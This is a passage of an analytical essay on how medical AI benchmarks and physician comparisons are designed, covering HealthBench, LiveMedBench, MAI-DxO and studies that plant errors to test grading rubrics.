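OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. Its 525 tasks cover consultations, medical writing and searching for evidence. OpenAI wanted the test to stay difficult for new models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from red teaming, in which physicians looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

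| Developer | System | Score at launch, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the benchmark and entered the winning system. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain over plain GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical product and how much from the benchmark's design.

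Choosing hard cases for a benchmark lowers some models' scores more than others'. Suppose 10% of ordinary cases are hard for model A, which scores 40% on them and 80% on the rest, for an average of 76%. If a benchmark raises the share of these hard cases to 35%, model A's average falls to 66%. Model B has different weaknesses and scores 76% on both groups. On the benchmark, it appears ten points better than model A, although the two are equally good in ordinary use.

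The same selection can make physicians look better relative to models. If physicians score 60% on both groups, they trail model A by 16 points on ordinary cases but by only six on the benchmark. A model's lead over physicians on such a benchmark may therefore understate its lead on ordinary cases, unless physicians find the selected cases just as hard. A score of 48% doesn't mean that about half of a model's everyday advice is bad.

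*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, uses a stricter filter. Experts graded answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the team removed every case with a combined score above 50%. The remaining cases are the ones where those three models did badly, so another model with different weaknesses has an advantage. Benchmark makers can reveal this bias by naming the models used for filtering and also reporting scores on an unfiltered sample.

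### What the authors did not foresee

The rubric for the woman with the headache may miss a drug interaction. Co-trimoxazole can greatly strengthen the effect of warfarin, so her blood may be clotting much less than usual. If the rubric's writers overlooked the antibiotic, the 90% answer would score no lower than a better one that gives the same advice, points out the interaction and tells her to ask for an urgent clotting test.

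As in the chest-pain case, the rubric also doesn't account for the dose. A fourth answer gives the same good advice but recommends two grams of paracetamol four times a day, twice the usual maximum. It is the most dangerous of these three answers, but it scores 90%, the same as the best one.

Both gaps matter more as models improve. A model that knows more than the physicians who wrote its rubric will more often make correct points that the rubric doesn't credit. Its remaining mistakes are also less likely to be the common ones those physicians would think to list. Nobody has a simple way to count missed insights, because someone would first have to recognise them. Missed errors are easier to count, because researchers can deliberately insert errors into answers.

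### Planting errors in otherwise unchanged answers

Farrow and colleagues began with o3's answers to the 500 HealthBench conversations and a list of 13 error types from the research literature, which clinicians helped to revise. The experiment then took five steps:

1. Two models decided which error types could fit each answer. A wrong dose, for example, requires an answer that mentions a drug. The experiment continued only if both agreed.
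2. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rewrote the answer with one error of that type and left the rest alone.
3. A program checked that the edit was small. For a wrong dose, it could change only a few words.
4. A model judge checked that the answer contained the intended error, still read naturally, and could plausibly lead to a different diagnosis or treatment. An answer that failed either check got one more attempt.
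5. GPT-4.1 scored the original and altered answers separately with HealthBench's own rubric.

This produced 1,921 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair differ only by a single known error, so a rubric that detects the error should give the altered answer a lower score.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked whether such errors matter. Two of them examined each of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, the advice for a child with an ear infection was to give aspirin instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen. Both reviewers objected because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness, in children.

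The two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs. Most disagreements were about invented evidence, exaggerated certainty, extra diagnoses and excessive urgency. For the other nine types of error, agreement was 84%. In one case, the altered answer cited a made-up registry of over 15,000 patients to support a figure on hair transplants that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought this would not affect care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to have the operation. The reviewers saw the altered passage highlighted, so their answers show how much the errors matter but not how often a clinician would notice them.

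The errors usually didn't lower the score. The altered answer scored lower in 31% of pairs, the same in 58% and higher in 11%. The table gives the results for each type. Its last column shows how often none of the rubric's conversation-specific criteria addressed the altered content, according to a majority of three language models.

| Error | Reviews that said care could change | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | No relevant criterion |
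|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 73% | 24% | 4% | 24% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 61% | 34% | 6% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 39% | 5% | 47% |
| Too much urgency | 72% | 47% | 42% | 12% | 47% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 94% | 34% | 56% | 11% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 56% | 13% | 41% |
| Conclusion stretched to too broad a group | 67% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 64% |
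| Wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 20% | 69% | 12% | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19% | 67% | 14% | 80% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 66% | 16% | 95% |
| Unwarranted certainty | 67% | 18% | 73% | 10% | 79% |
| Wrong cut-off or target value | 100% | 16% | 72% | 12% | 88% |
| Failure to ask for needed information (six pairs) | 56% | 0% | 67% | 33% | 33% |

Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose, a wrong cut-off or too little urgency judged that the error could change care. The rubrics usually caught the lack of urgency but rarely the wrong numbers. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will expect some answers to understate the urgency, and will write a criterion for that. To catch a wrong cut-off, the physician would have to guess, before seeing an answer, which of its many numbers will be wrong.

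Even the small falls in the table are partly noise. When GPT-4.1 graded the same answers again on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of pairs. For wrong cut-offs, the score fell in 16% of pairs and rose in 12%, which is hardly better than chance.

Missing criteria only partly explain why scores didn't fall. For answers with a missing step, the rubric had a relevant criterion in about two-thirds of cases, but the score fell in only a third. Across all error types, a relevant criterion favoured the original answer only 22 percentage points more often than it favoured the altered one. Sometimes the judge overlooked the change, and sometimes the criterion covered the right topic but was too loose to exclude the error. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a similar set of pairs, the score fell in 40% of cases instead of 31%, but the most common result was still no change.

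Errors were also harder to detect in the answers of models that do well on HealthBench. In a separate comparison, the score fell in 31% of pairs based on answers from o3, 39% for Kimi K3 and 47% for OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model that scores 19% on HealthBench. Errors seem harder to detect in longer answers, but length explained less than half of the difference.

The experiment shows that an answer can contain a serious error and keep its score. It isn't evidence of how many real mistakes HealthBench misses, because the planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own, and nobody had verified that o3's original answers were free of errors.

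### Attempts to catch the missing errors

Longer rubrics did not help much. In HealthBench, rubrics with more criteria produced fewer tied scores, but the additional differences favoured the altered answer about as often as the original. Adding criteria about diet, for example, does not help a grader detect a wrong dose.

Farrow and colleagues also tried a rubric that named the 13 error types, with a seven-point penalty for each. The judge now caught 91% of answers with invented evidence, 86% with too much urgency and 62% with a wrong treatment. It caught only 31% of wrong doses, 17% of wrong cut-offs and 2% of missing steps. If a criterion requires the right dose without stating it, the judge has to know the dose already.

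The judge's success at detecting invented evidence is doubtful. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, the judge still called 29 of the 30 fabricated, sometimes on the grounds that the publication date was in the future. It also wrongly flagged eight out of ten real studies from before 2024. It seems to have flagged almost any study it was asked about, which would penalise a model for citing new research correctly. Another criterion, for failing to ask for needed information, flagged about 45% of the original answers.

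The last remedy gave the judge evidence from outside the rubric. For 380 pairs of answers with equal rubric scores, GPT-4.1 broke each answer into about 32 claims, searched the web for each one and decided whether the results supported it. It extracted the planted error as one of these claims in 88.7% of pairs and flagged 87.5% of those errors as unsupported, so it caught the error in about 78% of pairs.

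However, the same check flagged the original wording in 55.3% of pairs. Some of the flagged passages may have been real mistakes by o3, and others correct statements for which the search found no support. Until someone checks them, the useful measure is the difference between 78% and 55%, which is much smaller than the detection rate alone suggests. A better collection of medical sources might widen that difference, but it would take more resources. A more thorough method that the team considered produced 170 claims per answer, too many for them to check.

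Web searches also cannot find what an answer leaves out, so the team excluded omissions from this test.

### Rubrics written by physicians and by models

Physician-written rubrics are expensive, and their format affects which answers score well. For ClinConsensus, 141 physicians produced the cases, and a physician other than the author reviewed each one. Zheng and colleagues gave each case exactly 30 yes/no criteria, because most cases in a pilot needed between 28 and 32. About 42% of the criteria apply to a single case, and the rest recur across cases. All criteria have equal weight, so one about tone can count as much as one about an emergency. The researchers leave weighting and explicit penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

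They worried that a model could collect credit for scattered details while missing the important steps, so they added a second score with a threshold of ten criteria:

credit for a case = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or zero if the answer meets fewer than ten

An answer that meets 15 of the 30 criteria gets 50% on the simple score and 29% on the threshold score. The 11 models, from 2025 and 2026, got between 39.6% and 52.1% on the simple score and between 17.8% and 32.9% on the threshold score.

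The threshold comes from answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases. Other physicians judged that these answers met 10.2 criteria on average. The median was nine, so at least half of them would get no credit under the threshold score. Many of those were probably useful answers that left out much of what a 30-item list includes. A model that writes at length will meet more of the criteria, and the threshold does not remove this advantage. Because all criteria count equally, an answer can also meet ten of them and miss important ones.

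*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the rubrics instead. It collects new cases every week from four online medical communities where verified physicians answer questions. One model extracts the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice. A second model searches medical literature and guidelines, and rejects the case if they contradict any part of the advice. A third model checks that everything in the case appears in the original discussion.

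A small model, Qwen3-4B, then identifies the main theme of the case and drops unrelated advice, such as recommendations on long-term diet in an emergency. It turns the remaining advice into criteria worth −10 to +10 points, including penalties for answers that contradict it. GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The version in the paper has 2,756 cases with about six criteria each. Of the 38 models tested, GPT-5.2 scored highest at 39.2%.

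This approach takes little enough work to keep up with new cases, which matters because 84% of the models did worse on cases published after their training data ended. But each rubric is now limited by one physician's reply on a website. If that physician forgot the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic, the rubric will omit it. If the physician wrongly blamed a virus for a bacterial infection, and the search found nothing to contradict this, a model that correctly recommends an antibiotic can lose points. A low score may therefore partly reflect sound advice that differed from what one physician wrote.

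Farrow and colleagues ran their planted errors on all three benchmarks for which they had suitable rubrics:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the rubrics | Average criteria per case | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | 11.4 | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| LiveMedBench | A model, from a physician's reply | 6.1 | 16% | 77% | 7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 2.2 | 7% | 89% | 4% |

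The model-written rubrics fall between the two physician-written sets, so whether a physician or a model wrote the rubrics does not determine the result. The sets also use different cases, so a fair test would give physicians and models the same cases with the same planted errors. HealthBench Professional's short rubrics probably explain much of its failure to detect errors, since two criteria can cover few of the facts in an answer.

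Model-written rubrics can be far more detailed when the model has a good source. In the team's earlier experiment with pairs of true and false answers, a tool called RubricHub wrote about 29 criteria per question, and 79% of them stated a fact a reader could look up. When the team removed these fact-checking criteria, the rubric's score on the hardest pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.66. The fall came mainly from ties, whose share rose from 3.6% to 39%, rather than from the rubric starting to prefer false answers.

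RubricHub worked under unusually favourable conditions because it had the research abstract from which the true answer came. A much simpler program, which only judged whether the abstract supported each answer, separated the pairs almost as well, so the rubric mainly restated knowledge from the abstract. Many of the rubric's details were also unnecessary, since 73% of the fact-checking criteria were met by neither the true nor the false answer.

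A model-written rubric is therefore limited by the source the model used, rather than by the physician who would have written it. That source may be another physician's reply, a published study or the model's own training. Relying on the model's training is the riskiest option for testing stronger models, because a model that has learned the same errors as they have will write a rubric that rewards those errors.

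The move can still be worthwhile. RubricHub also compares strong answers and adds criteria for what makes one of them exceptional. If a single model's answer mentioned the interaction with the woman's antibiotic, the benchmark's makers could add it to the rubric even though no physician had thought of it. A physician could confirm the interaction in a drug reference within minutes, and the makers could then rescore every saved answer. They would have to search all the models' answers for such points and for unexpected errors, because additions drawn from one model's successes would favour that model. But there may be no reference that gives the number of hours the woman can safely wait, and a physician approving a criterion about that would again have to rely on judgment.

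## Physicians as the comparison group

A confirmed diagnosis or a rubric is enough to score a model, but a claim that it outperforms physicians also depends heavily on the conditions the comparison physicians worked under.

A family doctor replying between appointments to the woman who hit her head while on warfarin might write only that she should go to an emergency department today, because warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely. That reply earns 15 of the 20 points in her rubric, or 75%. A model that also recommends paracetamol and lists the warning signs earns 100%. The doctor may have known all of this and left it to the emergency staff. Given an hour, a drug reference and an instruction to write a complete reply, the same doctor might also score 100%, and might notice the interaction with her antibiotic that the rubric's writers missed.

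A claim that a model beats physicians means little unless the reader knows the physicians' specialty and experience, the time and tools they had, the kind of answer they had to give, and who graded it. The best-known studies differ on all of these.

### Physicians editing a model's drafts

When OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025, The Decoder reported the company's claim that its latest models outperformed doctors on the benchmark. In the most informative comparison, OpenAI gave physicians replies drafted by its models and asked them to write better ones. The physicians improved the drafts from 2024 models, but their edited versions of drafts from April 2025 models scored no higher than the originals.

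Having physicians edit a finished draft rules out several explanations for a low human score that are unrelated to medical skill. They don't have to write a page of advice or guess how much detail the rubric rewards, and they can keep the draft's whole score by changing nothing. If the draft lacks something they know, adding one sentence can earn the points. These physicians came from the group that built the benchmark, so their failure to raise the score is direct evidence that the models had overtaken the benchmark's creators on their own measure.

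A physician can correct an error in a model's draft without raising its score, so a failure to raise the score isn't evidence that physicians could no longer spot errors. Suppose a draft for a woman on warfarin meets every positive criterion but recommends twice the usual maximum dose of paracetamol. A physician corrects the dose, which no criterion covers, and cuts the list of warning signs because the emergency staff will explain them. The edited reply is safer, but cutting the list lowers its score from 100% to 90%.

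When Farrow and colleagues planted a wrong dose, the HealthBench score usually stayed the same, so correcting one would presumably seldom raise the score. The result is also an average, so physicians may have repaired a few dangerous drafts while slightly lowering the scores of many good ones.

HealthBench Professional addresses a different complaint, that researchers deny physicians the time and references they would normally use. According to The Decoder, its physicians had unlimited time and access to the web. TokenFeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs* reports that they scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

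Only one product had that 15-point lead. Plain GPT-5.4 was just 4.4 points above the physicians, Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with them, and Grok 4.20 was well behind. The benchmark favors tasks that models find hard, which probably narrowed the gap. But even with unlimited time, physicians had little reason to write down what the reader already knew, and this could have widened the gap where a criterion rewarded including it. Their score of 43.7 measures what they wrote, which may be much less than what they knew.

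### MAI-DxO and the effect of reference materials

In most benchmarks, someone has already gathered the facts of the case. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a test in which the physician or model has to ask for them. The team, from Microsoft, turned 304 clinicopathologic conferences into exchanges that run as follows:

1. The physician or model reads two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped.
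2. At each turn, the physician or model can ask about the patient's history and examination, order specific tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the whole case file, supplies only the findings requested. It turns down vague requests and does not interpret results.
4. A second language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, since a diagnosis that close would hardly change the treatment.
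5. A program adds up the cost, at $300 per visit plus a US hospital price for each test.

Physicians and models often requested tests that the published case did not mention. In early trials the gatekeeper answered that the result was not available, which revealed that the test would not lead toward the diagnosis. The team therefore had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis. But real laboratory tests sometimes mislead, so invented results that always fit the case make it easier to diagnose than it would be in practice.

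Microsoft's own entrant, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five. One member keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth monitors the cost and a fifth checks the output. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 alone identified antibiotic toxicity as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

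The 2025 comparison group was 21 physicians from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted the 56 most recent cases through the same text interface as the models, without search engines, language models or other online sources. On average they diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly at a cost of $2,963 per case, and the best physician reached 41%. With o3, MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at about $2,400 per case in a cheap setting and 85.5% at $7,184 in its most accurate one. These two scores cover all 304 cases, but using the larger set did not favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on the recent 56. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's announcement (King and Nori, 2025), described the accuracy as more than four times that of experienced physicians.

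Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban references, since the journal's cases are online and a search could turn up the answer. But the ban also took away what a doctor with a puzzling patient would consult first. The researchers set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

*Science* published a new version of the study on 22 October 2026, with GPT-5 as the main model. This time some physicians could use reference materials. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives physicians' accuracy on the conference cases as 36% with references and 22% without. The new version also includes 325 emergency department cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of hospital records. The physicians had references for these too, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its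 New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

| Cases and conditions | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, conference cases, no references | 19.9% | 79.9% | 60 | 4.0 |
| 2026, conference cases, no references | 22% | 83.2% | 61 | 3.8 |
| 2026, conference cases, with references | 36.1% | 83.2% | 47 | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases, with references | 46.8% | 80.3% | 34 | 1.7 |

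The two groups without references scored nearly the same, although the studies were a year apart, so the references, rather than better doctors, probably account for most of the rise to 36.1%. A claim of "four times more accurate" holds only against physicians who could not look anything up. The system was a little over twice as accurate as physicians with references, which is still a large lead.

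Access to references also improved the physicians' accuracy more than the simulated panel improved GPT-5's. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the conference cases. The panel added about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case. References added 14 points for the physicians. In the emergency cases, the panel did not significantly improve accuracy or cost, so nearly all of the lead there came from the underlying model.

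The choice of cases also changed the result. Physicians scored 11 points higher on the emergency cases than on the conference cases, while MAI-DxO scored three points lower. A generalist may never see most of the rare diseases in the conference cases.

The emergency cases have weaker reference answers, however. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of these cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If those 71 are typical, a system that was always right would match only about 82% of the uncorrected diagnoses. MAI-DxO's 80.3% would then be close to a perfect system's expected score, and some of the physicians' apparent errors would be errors in the reference answers.

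### Generalists against cases for specialists

As UA.News points out, the 2026 study's comparison still included no specialists or hospital teams, who usually handle such cases. A kidney specialist would presumably do much better than a family doctor on the kidney cases, and a hospital sends each case to the right department.

Nori and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2025. They recruited only generalists because the conferences cover so many fields, and they acknowledge that such doctors would refer the harder cases. They also argue that no physician could master all of those fields, and ask whether a model should be compared with one doctor or an entire hospital team. This defence of the design is reasonable, but it limits the claim to doctors working without the help they would normally seek on such cases.

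If five generalists are each right in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of cases. A real group would do worse, because some cases are too hard for all its members and because the group has to recognise the correct suggestion when one member makes it. The 2025 study collected 764 diagnoses for its 56 cases, about 14 per case, so its data could show how often at least one physician found the answer. That figure would be a better guide to a team's potential than the average individual score, but it would not be a substitute for testing specialists.

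The lack of healthy patients is harder to defend. Every conference ends in a disease, usually a serious one and never something harmless. A system is therefore not penalized for proposing rare diseases too readily, while a generalist's habit of considering common and harmless causes first lowers the generalist's score. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms and that the result may not apply to everyday conditions.

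### Two internists and 76 emergency patients

A comparison with real hospital patients avoids some of these problems. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 series in several experiments, including one on patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Science* published the final version in April 2026. M3 Global Research gives its title as "Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician", without the word "superhuman".

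The researchers randomly selected patients from two weeks of admissions and took the text of their records at three points: at triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor; after the emergency doctor's examination; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Adam Rodman, a senior author, said in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that the team did not preprocess the data. Two internists and the models each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other internists, who had already established the final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, scored the lists without knowing their source.

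At triage, o1 named the disease exactly or very closely for 51 of the 76 patients (67.1%), and the better internist did so for 42 (55.3%). If these were two separate samples of patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −4 to 27 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because everyone read the same records, but the difference is only nine patients.

The lead also shrank as the records grew. The preprint, which covers 79 patients, gives results for all three moments.

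| Moment | o1 | Better internist | Other internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

By admission, o1 was ahead of the better internist by three patients. Its lead was largest at triage, when there was the least to read. This fits the finding that GPT-5 can often list the right disease after reading a few dozen words of a conference, and a list of five diagnoses leaves room for informed guesses. The lead may still be useful, because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment the most at triage.

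Including more patients would have made the comparison between o1 and these two internists more precise, but would have provided little information about physicians in general. The two internists differed by up to ten points, so the model's lead might have doubled or disappeared with another pair.

Some of the other experiments have the opposite weakness of many physicians but few cases. For management decisions, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's answers to five cases with 199 sets of answers from physicians who had used conventional resources in an earlier study. The model scored 49 points higher, with a confidence interval from 32 to 66. On six diagnostic cases, its median score was 97% against the physicians' 74%, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 41 points. In both experiments, the team's graders scored only the model's answers, so if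 they were more generous than the graders in the earlier studies, the difference would look like an advantage for the model. The gap on the management cases is so wide that generous grading is unlikely to explain all of it.

The format of the answer also affected the comparison. Graders used a ten-point scale to score how well written answers to 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, documented the reasoning behind them. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, senior physicians on 28 of 80 and residents on 16 of 80. But there was no significant difference between the model and the physicians in how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss they named at triage. The model's advantage was in writing out its reasoning, a task that suits a language model and that busy doctors often skip.

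The specialty of the two comparison physicians is also open to objection. They were internists, while emergency physicians do this work every day, and with a different aim. An emergency physician seeing a man with chest pain wants to know whether he could die in the next hour and whether he can safely go home, and can often leave the exact diagnosis until later. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions usually concern urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next, and they describe their test of second opinions as a proof of concept. The choice of internists is easier to defend because all of the patients went on to a general medical ward or intensive care, where internists commonly take over. But that also means nobody in the study was well enough to go home, so it could not test the decision to discharge a patient.

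### Cases that exist only as text

In all of these studies the physicians worked from text. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, or notice that he hesitates before answering a question about alcohol. Physicians can't use this skill on written cases, so they are compared with language models only on the part of their work that the models do best.

The comparison physicians and the models had the same text, so the comparison was fair as a test of reading records. But someone had to examine the patient to produce that text. In the Boston study, the record at the second moment already included the emergency doctor's notes on the decisions made, and the record at admission included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. A model that reads these is partly building on other doctors' conclusions. This matters for any claim that the model could do the first doctor's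 job, but not for using it to give second opinions, which is what Brodeur and colleagues set out to test. According to Scientific Frontline, the researchers say their results do not suggest that AI systems are ready to practise medicine autonomously.

Wu and colleagues, whose NOHARM benchmark also consists of text, note that leaving out images could understate the performance of systems that depend on them, but argue that much of the information medical tests can assess is in the text anyway. Their evidence is that models score well on examination questions and imaging benchmarks even without the images. This is a weak defence, because those scores suggest that the wording of the questions gives the answers away, and they show little about what a doctor would learn by looking at the patient.

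### Physicians with a model's help

A comparison group without AI is also becoming less realistic, since Wu and colleagues put the share of American physicians who use language models at 66%. The data that Brodeur and colleagues reused include an early test of physicians using a language model. On the six diagnostic cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, only two points more than those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

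Wu and colleagues ran a larger trial in April 2026, with 101 physicians who had finished their training: 46 in internal medicine, 32 in family medicine, 21 in emergency medicine and two in general practice. Half worked in academic medical centres. Each wrote management plans for six of the NOHARM consultations, two under each of three conditions:

- conventional resources, meaning internet searches and medical references but no AI tools
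- a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model at the time when instructed to give complete advice
- any resource they liked, including commercial clinical AI tools

Every physician worked under all three conditions, so one who was unusually good or brief affected all three averages. The researchers also balanced the order of the conditions. The same automatic grader scored the physicians' 606 plans and the models' replies against the same rubrics, and the physicians had nearly the same instructions as the models in the main comparison. Few other studies match people and models this closely.

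Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. The gains were modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. One reason is that physicians did not always use the AI available to them. The chat transcripts come from only 72 of the 101 physicians. When Wu and colleagues compared plans by whether the physician had used AI, the difference was larger. That comparison is less reliable than the randomized one, because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill from those who did not, or may have used it for particular kinds of cases.

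Physicians who used the assistant averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, and longer conversations were not associated with better scores. The transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that physicians left out of their plans, and that physicians also included appropriate actions the assistant had not mentioned. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their plans, good and bad, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations. The physicians therefore still knew useful things that the assistant had not supplied, even though they scored lower overall.

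An assisted physician may score low because they overlooked a suggestion, rejected it for a good reason that the panel had not considered, or thought it too obvious to write down, which is especially plausible for counselling and follow-up. The transcripts and plans show what the assistant suggested and what the physician kept, but not why. Asking the physicians about a sample of the suggestions they dropped would show how many lost points reflect poor judgment and how many reflect short answers.

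## Physicians and language models as graders

A comparison between physicians and models also depends on who grades the answers. A grader who knows that a language model wrote an answer may mark it down out of distrust, or be lenient because it is impressive for a machine. Blinded grading guards against this by hiding the author. A careful version has six steps:

1. A coordinator gives the physicians and the models the same case, collects their answers and removes the names.
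2. A program displays all the answers in one layout, since headings and bullet points can give a model away.
3. The coordinator shuffles the answers. If graders see them in pairs, chance also decides which one appears on the left.
4. Each grader scores the answers alone, following the same written instructions. Some answers go to two graders, so that the researchers can measure how well they agree.
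5. Graders who disagree discuss the answer and settle on a final score, or the researchers average their scores.
6. A statistician analyses the scores under code names and learns only afterwards which system is which.

Blinding does not help the grader decide whether an answer is right. Without a confirmed diagnosis to compare the answer with, the grader may have to rely on an impression, which depends on both their knowledge of the subject and how convincing the answer sounds.

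In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties. For each pair, they chose which answer was more accurate, more useful, more complete, better sourced and easier to verify, without a reference answer. Half of the submissions took about two minutes or less, which is enough time to read both answers but not to look up many of their claims.

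Two physicians rating the same pair of answers on a five-step scale were within one step of each other about 75% of the time. Ratings chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the questions, and only 0.09 on the question of which answer was easier to verify.

### The Bond score

The Bond score is a scale from 0 to 5, skipping 1, for grading a list of possible diagnoses against the confirmed one. A list that includes the correct diagnosis earns 5, even if that diagnosis comes last. Other lists score lower the further their closest entry is from the correct diagnosis, and a list with nothing close earns 0. In the chest-pain case, the confirmed diagnosis is aortic dissection. If the closest entry on a list is a leaking aneurysm, a bulge in the same artery, one grader might give 4 and another 3.

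Researchers must then decide which scores count as correct. In their experiment with short openings, Buckley and colleagues counted only a score of 5. Brodeur and colleagues also counted very close diagnoses in their emergency results, so the two rules could give different accuracies for the same lists of diagnoses.

The scale can also make graders seem to agree more than they do. Buckley and colleagues count two Bond scores as agreeing if they are within one point. On the clinicopathologic conferences, the physicians' average score was 88% of the maximum, or 4.4 points, so at most about a fifth of the scores can have been 2 or lower. A grader who gave every list a 4 without reading it would agree with the physicians about 80% of the time or more. The problem would show up in kappa, which would be zero for such a grader. The physicians' kappa with each other was 0.68.

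### Mistaking the model for the expert

Published conferences include an expert's written discussion, so researchers can compare a model's reasoning with an expert's. Buckley, Conci and colleagues did this with Dr. CaBot, the system they also tried on undiagnosed patients. Five internists, two senior and three in training, read 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert. They correctly identified the author of 16 of the 62 texts (26%).

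Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. If the 16 correct answers came from eight pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 43%, which is still below chance. The researchers conclude that the physicians could not distinguish the two. More exactly, the physicians noticed a difference but usually misinterpreted it. One found "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the expert's.

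CaBot's instructions explain much of this. The system received two published discussions of similar cases, with instructions to copy their style. Its prompt also discouraged bullet points and ruled out closing sections with titles such as "Conclusion". The developers refined it on nine other cases until it sounded more like an expert.

The physicians also rated 44 of the texts, from 22 cases, on scales from 1 to 5. They rated CaBot higher on all four qualities: the list of diagnoses overall, the justification for each diagnosis, the citations, and how engaging the text was for a learner. The physicians didn't know who had written each text, but they usually took CaBot for the human. If they trusted human writing more, this mistake would have raised CaBot's ratings. The researchers could check this by comparing ratings from the pairs that physicians labelled correctly with ratings from the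 rest, although physicians labelled few pairs correctly.

None of the four scales separately records whether a discussion reached the confirmed diagnosis. A higher justification rating could mean that CaBot reasoned better or that it explained a wrong diagnosis more persuasively. Every conference has a confirmed diagnosis, so scoring the same texts against it would help distinguish these possibilities.

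### Length, style and the appearance of authority

Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians that draws on the medical literature, with three general models. They report each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The table separates comparisons in which the system's answer was longer from those in which it was shorter.

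| System | Accuracy, longer answer | Accuracy, shorter answer | Completeness, longer answer | Completeness, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +36 | +17 | +55 | +12 |
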